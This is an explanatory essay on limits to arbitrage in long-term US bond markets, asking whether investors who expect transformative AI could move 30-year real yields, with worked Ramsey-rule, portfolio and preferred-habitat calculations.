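# Limits to arbitrage in long-term bond markets when a minority expects transformative AI

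## Why expected transformative AI should show up in long-term interest rates

Limits to arbitrage are the risks, costs and constraints that stop informed investors from correcting a wrong price. They bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence that began in January 2023, when the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis). Standard economic models imply that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI either to multiply economic growth or to wipe out humanity. Rates were low, and the three economists took this as evidence that investors expected neither. Their inference also assumes that investors who did expect either outcome, even if they were few, had the means and the motive to move rates.

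Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is too vague for a model, so *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay, splits it into two cases. In the first, AI is aligned, meaning it acts in line with human values, and it pushes growth in world output above 30% a year. In the second, AI is unaligned and causes human extinction. A technology that added a percentage point or two to annual growth would not count as transformative, though it would matter a great deal to economists.

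### Bonds, yields and short positions

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The US government borrows $1,000, pays the bondholder a fixed rate of interest (the coupon) and returns the $1,000 (the principal) at the end of the term. The coupon is fixed, but the bond's resale price can change. In an example from *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide by the US brokerage regulator FINRA, an investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with a 6% coupon, and a year later comparable new bonds pay 7%. Buyers will no longer pay $1,000 for the old bond, but they will pay about $935, because at that price its nine remaining coupons and the final repayment also return 7% a year. A bond's yield is this annual return at its current price, so when the price falls, the yield rises.

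An ordinary bond promises a fixed number of dollars, regardless of what they will buy, so its yield is nominal. If it yields 5% while consumer prices rise by 3% a year, the holder's purchasing power grows by about 2% a year, which is the real yield. Investors in ordinary bonds have to guess the real yield because they don't know future inflation, but they can observe it directly in the market for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal of these bonds follows consumer prices, and the government pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. After a year of 3% inflation, a $1,000 TIPS with a 2% coupon has a principal of $1,030, on which a year's interest is $20.60. Because the payments adjust for inflation, the yield at which TIPS trade is a real yield. For 19 November 2026, the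 Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) shows a nominal 30-year yield of 5.40% and a real one of 3.24%. The gap of 2.16 percentage points is roughly the average inflation rate at which the two bonds would pay the same.

TIPS yields are a slightly imperfect measure because they include compensation for the risk that real rates will change and for TIPS being harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions to be small, and certainly smaller than the errors from estimating expected inflation and subtracting it from a nominal yield.

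Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to changes in its yield. A bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point (100 basis points). Bonds with later payments have longer durations. One fund of long-dated TIPS that Chow and colleagues mention had a duration of 20, so a one-point rise in yields would have cost its holders about a fifth of their money.

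An investor who expects such a rise can short a bond by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. Suppose the bond has a duration of 10 and sells for $1,000. If its yield rises by one percentage point, buying it back costs about $900, and the short seller keeps about $100, minus fees and the interest the lender would have received in the meantime. If the yield falls by one percentage point, the short seller loses about the same amount.

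### From the wish to save to the interest rate

The link between AI and bonds runs through a household's decision about how much to save. Consider a household that can lend one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. Lending costs it the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought today, which economists write as u′(C₀), the marginal utility of consumption at today's level C₀. In return it gets 1 + r dollars next year, each worth u′(C₁). The household marks that future satisfaction down twice, by a factor β because it is impatient and by a factor s, the probability that it will be alive to enjoy the money. It stops adjusting its savings when cost and benefit match:

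u′(C₀) = β · s · (1 + r) · u′(C₁)

An extra dollar means less to a rich household than to a poor one. The usual way to express this is to set u′(C) equal to C to the power of −σ, where σ says how fast the value of a dollar falls as consumption rises. With σ = 1, a household that consumes twice as much gets half as much out of one more dollar. If consumption grows at rate g, the condition becomes

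1 + r = (1 + g)^σ / (β · s)

and taking logarithms gives, approximately, the formula that economists know as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ combines impatience and the risk of death. The term σg reflects the wish to smooth consumption rather than be poor now and rich later.

Explosive growth raises the interest rate through the second term. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be many times richer in ten years have little reason to save and would rather borrow. When everyone wants to borrow and hardly anyone wants to lend, the interest rate rises until enough people change their minds. The size of the effect depends heavily on σ. The range that Chow and colleagues give corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 5 (they write the rule with the inverse of σ), so the same jump in growth would add 14 to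 140 percentage points, and even 14 would be far outside modern experience.

A 2% annual chance of human extinction raises ρ, and therefore r, by about two percentage points, whatever happens to growth. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that the world ends next year and otherwise expects the same income. That person would gladly borrow $10 at any interest rate below 100%, because there may be nobody left to repay it. Expected extinction and expected rapid growth therefore both raise the interest rate.

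The evidence that the rule describes real markets is decent where growth is concerned. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They concede that the periods overlap and that the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than appear in the charts. The academic version of their paper also uses professional forecasts from 89 countries, and real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But nearly all of this evidence concerns growth of a few percent a year, so applying the rule to 30% growth is an extrapolation that rests on the theory.

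There is almost no evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, and the closest studies are of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism, but they don't measure its effect on national interest rates. Not all economists accept that the rule would still hold after AI arrives. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises to 11% and the risk-free rate still falls to near zero.

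### The argument of January 2023

At the end of 2022 the 30-year US real yield was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as recently as March. Such low yields were normal for the period. In FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a monthly series that starts in February 2010, no month before 2023 averages more than 2.2%. Yields were even lower in Britain, which sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to maturity gets back about 30% of the purchasing power invested. It is hard to imagine that anyone who took explosive growth or extinction seriously would have bought it.

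To estimate how high yields should have been, Chow and colleagues used a forecast from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when there would be enough computing power to match the human brain. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in a 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update. They smoothed the update into a 2% chance in each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They used a 15% chance that such an AI would be unaligned, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a now-closed philanthropic fund. In their model, growth is 1.8% until transformative AI arrives, after which either the world ends or growth jumps to 30%.

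Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real yield of 2.8%. Under Cotra's timelines it gives 5.9%.

A rough reconstruction shows where the three extra points come from. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply a 37% chance that no transformative AI arrives in the 30 years. If transformative AI always means extinction, a bond that matures in 30 years is useful to its holder only in that 37% of cases, and its yield has to rise from 2.8% to 6.3% to compensate. If it always means growth, the holder survives to collect, but ten years of growth at 30% make people almost 14 times richer, so an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. The payment is then nearly as useless as in the extinction case, and the model gives a yield of 5.8%. The estimate therefore doesn't need precise odds of alignment, since moving them from one extreme to the other changes the yield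 by only half a point.

Timelines are another matter. Chow and colleagues ran the model on a range of them:

| Probability of transformative AI, as assumed in January 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

People debated these timelines at the start of 2023, and they are now of historical interest. The forecasters who expected transformative AI soonest defended the last two rows, which give even odds of it arriving within ten and within five years. Real yields had never passed 5% in the authors' data, which start in 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. Markets had plainly not priced in a rise of 6.5 points, let alone 13, and the authors concluded that they were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines.

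The upper rows support much less. Without AI, the model predicts a yield of 2.8%, but the actual yield was 1.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the model's simplicity (it omits precautionary saving, for instance) and advises readers to look at the differences between scenarios and ignore the levels. That is fair, but the 1.2-point error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The 30-year real yield had also risen by two points during 2022 alone, which the paper attributes to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Nobody could have picked out a half-point rise amid such large moves and traced it to AI. Low yields were strong evidence that the market as a whole was not pricing in a 50% chance of transformative AI within a decade, but little evidence about whether it was pricing in a 10% chance within two decades.

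In an appendix, Chow and colleagues explain why they did not use share prices. Shares would be worth nothing after extinction, so their prices can reflect only the hopeful half of the forecast. Even if AI goes well, a government might seize the profits, or the winning company might not be publicly listed. The most serious difficulty is that a share price is the present value of future profits, so if AI raises both the profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, the price can rise or fall. One reader objected that this applies much less to particular industries than to the stock market as a whole, and cited the chipmaker Nvidia, which had gained about 161% in less than a year. That gain is some evidence of what investors expect, but a chipmaker can do that well out of an AI boom that falls far short of 30% growth.

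### Long timelines or a wrong price

Chow and colleagues concluded from low yields that either markets were right and transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were wrong and real yields were too low. In the second case, anyone who recognized the error could profit by betting that yields would rise or by borrowing cheaply before they did.

They leaned towards the first because of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information, so trading on that information earns no excess return. If a price is wrong, investors can make money by trading against it, and their trading pushes the price towards where it should be. They also estimated the money at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt with an average duration of about 4, so a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut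 its value by 12%, or some $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for slightly more than half of that sensitivity, and counting only those gave a cautious estimate of $1 trillion. They found it implausible that astute investors would pass up that much profit.

The figure is the combined loss that all holders of long Treasury bonds would suffer if yields rose. A single short seller's potential gain depends on how large a position they can build and keep, and on whether yields rise while the position is still open.

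The essay allows for the second conclusion, that the market might be failing to anticipate transformative AI "due to various limits to arbitrage". A bet on rising yields is not arbitrage in the strict sense of a riskless profit. Yields can fall before they rise, and a trader may be unable to hold the position in the meantime. An unaligned AI might also kill everyone before the market noticed anything. The essay mentions these risks but does not explore them further.

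One early commenter on the paper argued that a market price is only the combined thinking of traders, weighted by their money. If few traders have thought about transformative AI, or if those who have control too little capital, the price contains no information about it. Another commenter replied that the reason for the missing information hardly matters. So much money is at stake that someone has a strong incentive to investigate, and inattention on that scale would itself be surprising. This reply answers the point about attention better than the point about capital, because traders with an incentive to find the truth may still lack the money to act on it.

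The Ramsey rule cannot settle this because it assumes that everyone shares one forecast. In actual markets, some investors, called believers here, assign a much higher probability than most to transformative AI arriving within the life of a 30-year bond. In January 2023, a believer who accepted the model and saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would have thought the 30-year real yield was 6.5 percentage points too low, while the pension fund on the other side of the trade considered it reasonable. By late November 2026, that yield was about 3.2%, twice its level at the end of 2022 but still well below what such a believer would have considered fair. The remaining question is whether believers can move the bond's price if they are right but remain a minority.

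## Whether AI would raise or lower long-term real yields

An investor who correctly expects transformative AI could still lose money by shorting bonds, because AI might not raise yields. Economists disagree about whether it would, including officials at the Federal Reserve. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, describe the disagreement as a dispute over r*, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances fade. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise r* because firms will borrow to invest in the technology and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran think AI will expand the economy's capacity so much that the Fed can hold real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy.

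Each theory in which AI lowers long-term real yields or leaves them unchanged alters an assumption behind the Ramsey rule. Some of these changes would ruin the believer's bet that yields will rise, while others would barely weaken it.

### Uncertain growth

The rule r = ρ + σg treats future growth as known. Chow and colleagues also give a version for growth that is uncertain:

r = ρ + g/ψ − Var/(2ψ²)

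Here g is expected growth and Var is the variance of growth. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how readily households move spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes. It is the inverse of σ, so g/ψ is the same growth term as before. The last term is new and lowers the rate. A dollar is worth most to people when they are poor, so savers who fear becoming poor will accept a low return on a guaranteed payment.

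Suppose that without AI, a household with a ψ of 0.5 and a ρ of 1% expects its consumption to grow by 2% over the coming year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The growth term adds 4 points to the interest rate and the uncertainty term subtracts about 0.1, so the rate is 4.9%. If AI doubles expected growth to 4% but raises the standard deviation to 16 points, the growth term adds 8 points, the uncertainty term subtracts 5.1, and the rate falls to 3.9%.

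That requires a lot of uncertainty, since a standard deviation of 16 points means roughly a one-in-six chance that consumption falls by more than 11% in a year. Much less uncertainty is enough over 30 years, because an error in the growth rate compounds. If households are unsure about average growth over the 30 years, the uncertainty term in the 30-year yield is 30 times the variance of that average, divided by 2ψ². Suppose households were certain of 2% annual growth, and AI changes this to an expected 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points, which means only a one-in-six chance that growth averages less than 1%. The growth term rises by 2 points, uncertainty subtracts 2.4, and the yield falls from 5.0% to 4.6%.

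The result depends on AI being able to leave people poorer than they would have been without it. Chow and colleagues point out that if AI raises consumption in some outcomes and lowers it in none, the rate rises however wide the range of outcomes. For example, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from technology firms' capital spending that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, and they model it as a series of rare booms that may or may not come. In their model, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point with moderate risk aversion, and by less than a tenth of a point with very high risk aversion. It never falls, because AI in their model can only add to output.

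A disaster that leaves people poorer lowers yields, because an extra dollar is especially valuable to those who live through it. The prospect of extinction raises yields, since money is worthless to people who don't survive. The belief that AI "will go badly" is therefore a reason to short bonds only if "badly" means extinction.

### Growth that leaves a dollar as useful as before

The growth term assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Chow and colleagues acknowledge two ways this assumption might fail. First, the economist Philip Trammell has shown that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high even as consumption grows without limit. Someone who becomes ten times richer would normally have little use for another dollar, but not if AI has meanwhile invented a treatment for ageing that costs everything they have. Second, people might care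 only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, in which case growth that raises everyone's consumption equally would not change the value of an extra dollar. In either case, expected growth would have no effect on the interest rate.

Nicholas Decker argues that interest rates could fall, in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* If goods keep their prices but become much better, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today, so people should save more and interest rates should fall.

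Decker's effect reaches the real yields on inflation-linked bonds only to the extent that official price indexes leave out improvements in quality. When statisticians notice that a $500 television has become twice as good, they record a fall in its price, which lowers the price index and the payments on TIPS. The indexes may well leave out much of the improvement when goods are entirely new.

These arguments rest on the strong assumption that the new things AI produces will offset almost all of the usual decline in the value of extra money as people get richer. The arguments also don't apply to extinction risk, which raises the interest rate in every model that Chow and colleagues survey, so a believer who mainly fears extinction can set them aside.

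### People who gain and people who hold bonds

The Ramsey rule assumes one representative household, so the household that gains from growth also sets the price of bonds. In the 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, different households do each. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that AI moves wealth towards households that own risky assets such as shares. The households that set the price of safe bonds miss out on those gains, and their wages may lose value too. They can expect to consume less even while the economy booms, which gives them a strong reason to save.

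With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 11% for everyone gives an interest rate of 12%. If the people who price bonds expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rate is zero, no matter how fast the rest of the economy grows. In Maresca's more elaborate model, the effect on yields is slightly negative at all maturities, according to the abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution. The gains appear instead in the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets), which rises from 6% to more than 20%.

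The effect on yields depends on who prices bonds. Investors' influence depends on how much money they have, so a worker with a small savings account has almost no influence on the 30-year yield. A rich household that owns both shares and bonds has much more, and because it expects to be richer, it should want to sell bonds and spend. Maresca's result therefore holds only if the large buyers of bonds are cut off from most of the gains from AI.

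Fear of losing jobs to AI could be enough to lower yields. PIMCO, a large bond manager, suggests that households with this fear will save more and put the money into safe assets. This fits a variant of the Ramsey rule in which the interest rate is ρ + σg minus a term for the income risk of the household keenest to save. Greater fear of job loss would lower the rate through that last term, but faster growth would still raise it through σg. The fear could plausibly outweigh the effect of growth if AI adds one percentage point to growth, but seems unlikely to do so if growth reaches 30%.

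Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, theorizes that AI shifts income to owners of capital, who save a larger share of it than workers do. These owners buy bonds, and their saving lowers the real interest rate over time. In his theory, optimism first raises the rate, while the owners of capital postpone consumption to pay for new equipment, and the rate ends up lower only once the equipment is in place.

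A 30-year bond spans both phases. Its yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over its life, plus some compensation for risk. Suppose short-term real rates would have stayed at 2.5% without AI, but AI raises them to 5% during a five-year investment boom and they then fall to 1.5% for the next 25 years. The average is 2.1%. A believer who foresaw the boom perfectly and shorted 30-year bonds would have lost money, even though short-term rates had doubled.

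### Safer public debt

US government bonds may also become safer if AI makes the economy grow faster. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), use the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt and, if markets fully priced it in, lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points.

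Their claim is about nominal yields and applies poorly to TIPS. In their breakdown, nearly two-fifths of the fall would come from lower expected inflation, which doesn't affect real yields. They also assume that the real interest rate rises about one-for-one with growth in the long run, as the Ramsey rule implies when σ = 1. Congress would also have to save the windfall, but it used up the surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003.

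Wachter and Wachter, who count only the premium that investors demand for default risk, estimate a far smaller effect. Two extra percentage points of growth would roughly halve the ratio of US debt to GDP over 30 years, compared with a world without AI, but this would offset only 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in the risk-free rate. Treasury yields have also tended to fall around the releases of major AI models, yet Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some direct evidence against the fiscal explanation. This channel could matter to someone betting on a half-point move in yields, but an investor who expects AI to raise them by several points can mostly ignore it.

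### A race for wealth before AI arrives

Maresca also makes one of the strongest arguments that AI would raise rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI will one day do all human work and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on the day AI arrives. In the baseline, the share is proportional to capital, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour.

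Capital now earns its owner the ordinary return and a larger claim on future AI wages. Money lent to someone else earns only interest, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate exceeds the return on capital. In equilibrium, all households save heavily, but none gains an advantage because the others are doing the same.

Maresca ran the model with Cotra's timelines and with those from Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose users expected AI sooner. In the version without competition, each household's share of labour stays the same regardless of its wealth, and only expected growth affects the interest rate.

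| Forecast | One-year rate, no competition | One-year rate, competition | 30-year rate, no competition | 30-year rate, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

The model's numbers are hard to take literally. Its households initially save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They also start with identical wealth and beliefs, so no household lends to another, and the interest rate is the one at which none would want to borrow or lend.

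A more serious weakness is the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labour. If they did, a dollar of bonds would carry the same claim on future wages as a dollar of capital, and the gap between the interest rate and the return on capital would close. Households would still rush to save, and the extra capital would lower both that return and the interest rate. Whether the race for wealth raises or lowers yields therefore depends on whether rich bondholders would be denied a share of AI labour when AI arrives. It isn't obvious why they would be, if the rich gain control of AI through politics or purchasing power.

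### The joint-hypothesis problem

Someone who expects transformative AI needs a model of what a yield should be before they can call it too low. Any test of whether a market price is right therefore tests both whether investors have used the available information and whether the tester's model of the price is correct. If the price looks wrong, investors may have neglected information, the model may be wrong, or both. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

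In January 2023, Chow and colleagues offered two readings of low real yields, that AI timelines are long or that the market is inefficient. If transformative AI wouldn't raise yields, there is a third reading, that investors might have expected it and priced it correctly.

How strongly a low real interest rate counts against transformative AI depends on the choice of model. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% and calls it "utterly at odds" with the arrival of such an AI within 20 years. But a one-year rate depends mainly on what people expect over the next year. In Maresca's model without competition for wealth, Cotra's timelines raise it from 2.8% to 3.05%, so a low one-year rate is almost no evidence about AI in the 2040s. With competition, the same timelines would put it near 10%, and a rate of 1.2% would be strong evidence against them.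 The 2023 paper also cites the 30-year real rate, then 1.6%, which is much better evidence, though only for someone who accepts that AI raises it.

The falls in yields around AI releases are just as ambiguous. Using a standard model with a representative investor, Andrews and Farboodi interpret them as a sign that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or begun to see extreme outcomes as less likely. If Maresca's 2026 model or Caballero's is right, the same falls could mean that investors had become more optimistic about AI.

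Data from before AI can narrow the range of models only a little. In Chow and colleagues' cross-country regressions, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real interest rates about half a point higher, on average, but expected growth accounted for only 1% to 27% of the variation in those rates. Economists have not explained recent moves either. Many estimates of r* for the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch, who checked the days around fiscal, AI and monetary news, call the rise a puzzle.

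Someone who says that the 30-year yield is one point too low is therefore claiming more precision than the field has. Someone who expects 30% growth predicts such a large rise in yields that an ordinary model error of a point or two hardly matters. Getting the sign wrong is worse for them, because if AI lowers yields, their loss grows with the size of the change AI brings.

### How doubt about the sign shrinks a bet

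Consider a believer who is certain that AI is coming and that the bond market will react within the year, and who doubts only the direction. They can short an inflation-linked bond with a single payment due in 20 years, so they gain about 20% of the position if its yield rises by one point and lose about as much if it falls by one. Let p be the probability they give to a rise, and x the size of the position as a multiple of their wealth. An investor with logarithmic utility, which is the case σ = 1, chooses x to maximize

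p · ln(1 + 0.2x) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − 0.2x)

and the answer is x = 5(2p − 1). At 90% confidence the believer shorts bonds worth four times their wealth. At 60% they short bonds worth exactly their wealth, although they still think that a rise is more likely than a fall.

The table adds a more cautious investor, with a risk aversion of 3 instead of 1, and a case in which the possible yield changes are unequal. The bond in that case starts at a real yield of 3%. AI either raises the yield by three percentage points, which cuts the bond's price by 44%, or lowers it by one, which raises the price by 22%.

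| Confidence that AI raises yields | One point either way, log utility | One point either way, risk aversion of 3 | Three points up or one down, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Believers probably face something closer to the unequal case. In Maresca's 2026 model yields fall only slightly, while in the models where AI raises yields they rise by several percentage points. With those payoffs, the short position is worth taking even if a rise and a fall are equally likely, and a believer would abandon it only if their confidence in a rise dropped to about one in three. Doubt about whether yields will rise therefore reduces the sensible size of the bet more than it weakens the case for making one. If confidence falls from 90% to 60%, the bet should shrink by half or more.

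Believers may also disagree about whether AI would raise or lower yields. Those convinced by Caballero or Decker should buy long-term bonds, offsetting sales by those who trust the Ramsey rule. If 60 of 100 equally rich believers each short a given amount of bonds and the other 40 each buy that amount, their net selling is a fifth of what it would be if all 100 were short.

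## How much capital it takes to move the 30-year yield

Suppose all believers think AI will raise yields and therefore short long-term bonds. Someone has to buy every bond they sell, so the yield rises until enough buyers come forward. How far it rises depends on how much the believers sell and how much extra risk other investors are willing to carry.

### A price under disagreement

The simplest model has one bond and one period, say a year. Investor i expects the bond to be worth Eᵢ at the end of the year and can buy it today at a price P. The number of bonds they want is

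xᵢ = Tᵢ(Eᵢ − P)/σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the bond's value at the end of the year and is unrelated to the σ in the Ramsey rule. Tᵢ is the investor's risk tolerance in dollars, which equals their wealth if they have logarithmic utility. Investors buy more when they expect a larger gain, tolerate more risk or face less of it. If they expect the price to fall, xᵢ is negative and they short the bond.

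Total demand has to equal S, the number of bonds in existence. Adding up everyone's demand and solving for the price gives

P = ΣTᵢEᵢ/T − Sσ²/T

where T is now the risk tolerance of all investors together. ΣTᵢEᵢ/T is an average of everyone's expectations, weighted by risk tolerance. Sσ²/T is a discount that pays investors for carrying risk, and it grows with the number of bonds they have to hold.

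Suppose a bond costs $100 and has a duration of 20, and believers have 2% of the total risk tolerance. Leaving aside the discount, which is the same with or without believers, everyone else expects the bond to be worth $100 in a year. Believers expect its yield to rise by three percentage points, about the increase that Chow and colleagues derived from Cotra's timelines. That would lower the price by $60. The average expectation, weighted by risk tolerance, is 0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × $40 = $98.80. Believers therefore lower the price by $1.20 and raise the yield by 0.06 percentage points, 2% of the rise they expect.

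That estimate is slightly too high, because duration overstates large price falls. If the bond makes a single payment in 20 years, a three-point rise in its yield costs the holder about $44, and the believers move the yield by only 0.045 points.

Chow and colleagues give a rough version of this rule in the January 2023 essay. They describe asset prices as something like a wealth-weighted average across investors, so a small elite that AI made rich could drive interest rates. But under this rule, believers who are not yet rich have very little influence. If investors with 2% of the wealth had thought in January 2023 that the 30-year real yield was 6.5 percentage points too low, they would have raised it by only 0.13 points. In 2022, the yield rose that much in less than a month on average.

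Believers can make up for having little capital by taking more risk with each dollar. The table shows how far they move the 30-year yield if they think it should be three percentage points higher.

| Believers' share of investors' wealth | As bold as other investors | Three times as bold | Ten times as bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02 points | 0.04 points | 0.14 points |
| 2% | 0.06 points | 0.17 points | 0.51 points |
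| 5% | 0.15 points | 0.41 points | 1.03 points |
| 10% | 0.30 points | 0.75 points | 1.58 points |
| 25% | 0.75 points | 1.50 points | 2.31 points |

Greater risk tolerance helps a good deal, but a group with 2% of the wealth and ten times the risk tolerance of everyone else still closes only a sixth of the gap.

Believers move the yield less if they are more uncertain about it than other investors. The model assumes that everyone sees the same risk in the bond. If they don't, each investor's weight becomes Tᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance that investor expects. Most investors might expect the yield to end the year about where it started, with a standard deviation of one point. A believer's average forecast of a three-point rise could combine a 50% chance of a six-point rise with a 50% chance that nothing unusual happens. That split adds a standard deviation of three points to the usual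 one point, so the believer faces ten times the variance and has a tenth of the weight. Believers with 2% of the wealth would then move the yield by less than one basis point. This probably overstates the effect, because the formula counts an unexpectedly large gain as a risk, and real investors don't mind those. But it is still a reason to doubt that believers are much bolder than other investors.

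The positions are also implausibly large. If the yield typically moves by a percentage point a year, the price of a bond with a duration of 20 moves by about 20%. A believer with logarithmic utility who expects the price to fall by 60% wants to short bonds worth about 15 times their wealth. They would go bankrupt if the yield fell by a third of a point, and no lender would finance the position. If they short bonds worth only twice their wealth, their effect on the yield drops from 0.06 points to 0.008.

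But the model covers only one year. If believers keep their short positions open for longer, buyers must hold the extra bonds for longer and want compensation for each year. For a bond with a single payment in 20 years, positions that everyone expects to last until it matures move the yield about ten times as much as positions that everyone expects to end within the year. That would raise the effect from 0.008 points to 0.08. The original estimate of 0.06 points is therefore fairly close, but only because its two largest errors happen to offset each other.

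### Investors who want long bonds at any price

Many owners of long-term bonds don't forecast what the bonds will be worth next year. A life insurer that has promised pensions for the 2050s wants bonds that pay out in the 2050s, and it may buy them whether they yield 2% or 4%. Vayanos and Vila (2021), in *A Preferred-Habitat Model of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, built a model of the bond market around such investors. Each prefers bonds of a particular maturity, called its habitat. Risk-averse arbitrageurs, in practice dealers and hedge funds, trade across maturities. When long-term yields are well above short-term ones, the arbitrageurs borrow at the short-term rate and buy long-term bonds, earning a premium for bearing the risk that yields will rise.

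In the simple model, such an insurer holds a fixed number of bonds and drops out of the average, so believers have a larger share of the risk tolerance among investors who respond to price. If believers have 2% of all risk tolerance and investors who ignore the price have half, believers have 4% of the rest and move the yield by 0.12 points. If investors who ignore the price have four-fifths, believers have 10% of the rest and move the yield by 0.30 points.

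When believers push the long-term yield up, arbitrageurs buy long bonds for the higher return, which pushes the yield back down. Limits to arbitrage therefore help the believers, because the less risk arbitrageurs can carry, the further the believers can move the yield.

The less pension funds and insurers respond to changes in yields, the less capital believers in transformative AI need to move the 30-year yield. But a pension fund that had been waiting for higher yields to lock in its future payments would buy as the believers sold, much as an arbitrageur would.

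The maturity of the bonds that believers sell may also matter. Vayanos and Vila find that if changes in the short-term interest rate are the only risk arbitrageurs face, sales of 30-year bonds and sales of five-year bonds move yields across all maturities in the same proportions, because arbitrageurs care only about their total exposure to the short rate. If demand from habitat investors also fluctuates unpredictably, the effects are more concentrated around the maturity sold. Believers who sell 30-year bonds would then move the 30-year yield more than a calculation for the whole market implies.

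Vayanos and Vila also calibrated the model and found that long-term yields react too little when a central bank announces its plans for short-term rates. Arbitrageurs have to take risk to bring long yields into line with expected short rates, and they do so only partly. A forecast that AI will raise short rates in the 2040s has to affect long yields through the same trades, and it comes from people with less authority over short rates than a central bank has. In the same calibration, central-bank bond purchases can move long yields more effectively than such announcements, especially if the bank concentrates on long maturities. Short sellers affect the market as a central bank selling bonds would, because each bond they sell leaves the rest of the market with one more to hold.

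### From dollars to basis points

Treasury debt outstanding was $31.8 trillion in September 2026, according to *US Treasury Securities Statistics* (2026) from SIFMA, the trade association of US securities firms. The better-known figure of $40 trillion, reported in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *US federal debt breaks through US$40 trillion for the first time*, includes $7.8 trillion that parts of the government owe to each other.

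Only a minority of this debt is long-term. Ordinary bonds issued with maturities of more than ten years made up 17% of marketable debt at the end of October 2025, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group that campaigns on the federal debt. That share of the 2026 total is about $5.4 trillion, which includes old bonds that are close to repayment. Bills and notes, which run for ten years or less, made up 74%. The remaining 9%, or roughly $2.9 trillion, consists of TIPS and floating-rate notes, and only some of the TIPS run for 30 years.

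To raise the 30-year real yield lastingly, believers must move the yield on ordinary 30-year bonds as well as on TIPS. If they sold only 30-year TIPS, the TIPS yield would rise while the ordinary yield did not change, and the inflation rate at which the two bonds pay the same would fall. Investors who still expected the old inflation rate could then buy TIPS and short ordinary bonds. Their trades would push the TIPS yield back down and spread the rest of the pressure over the much larger ordinary market.

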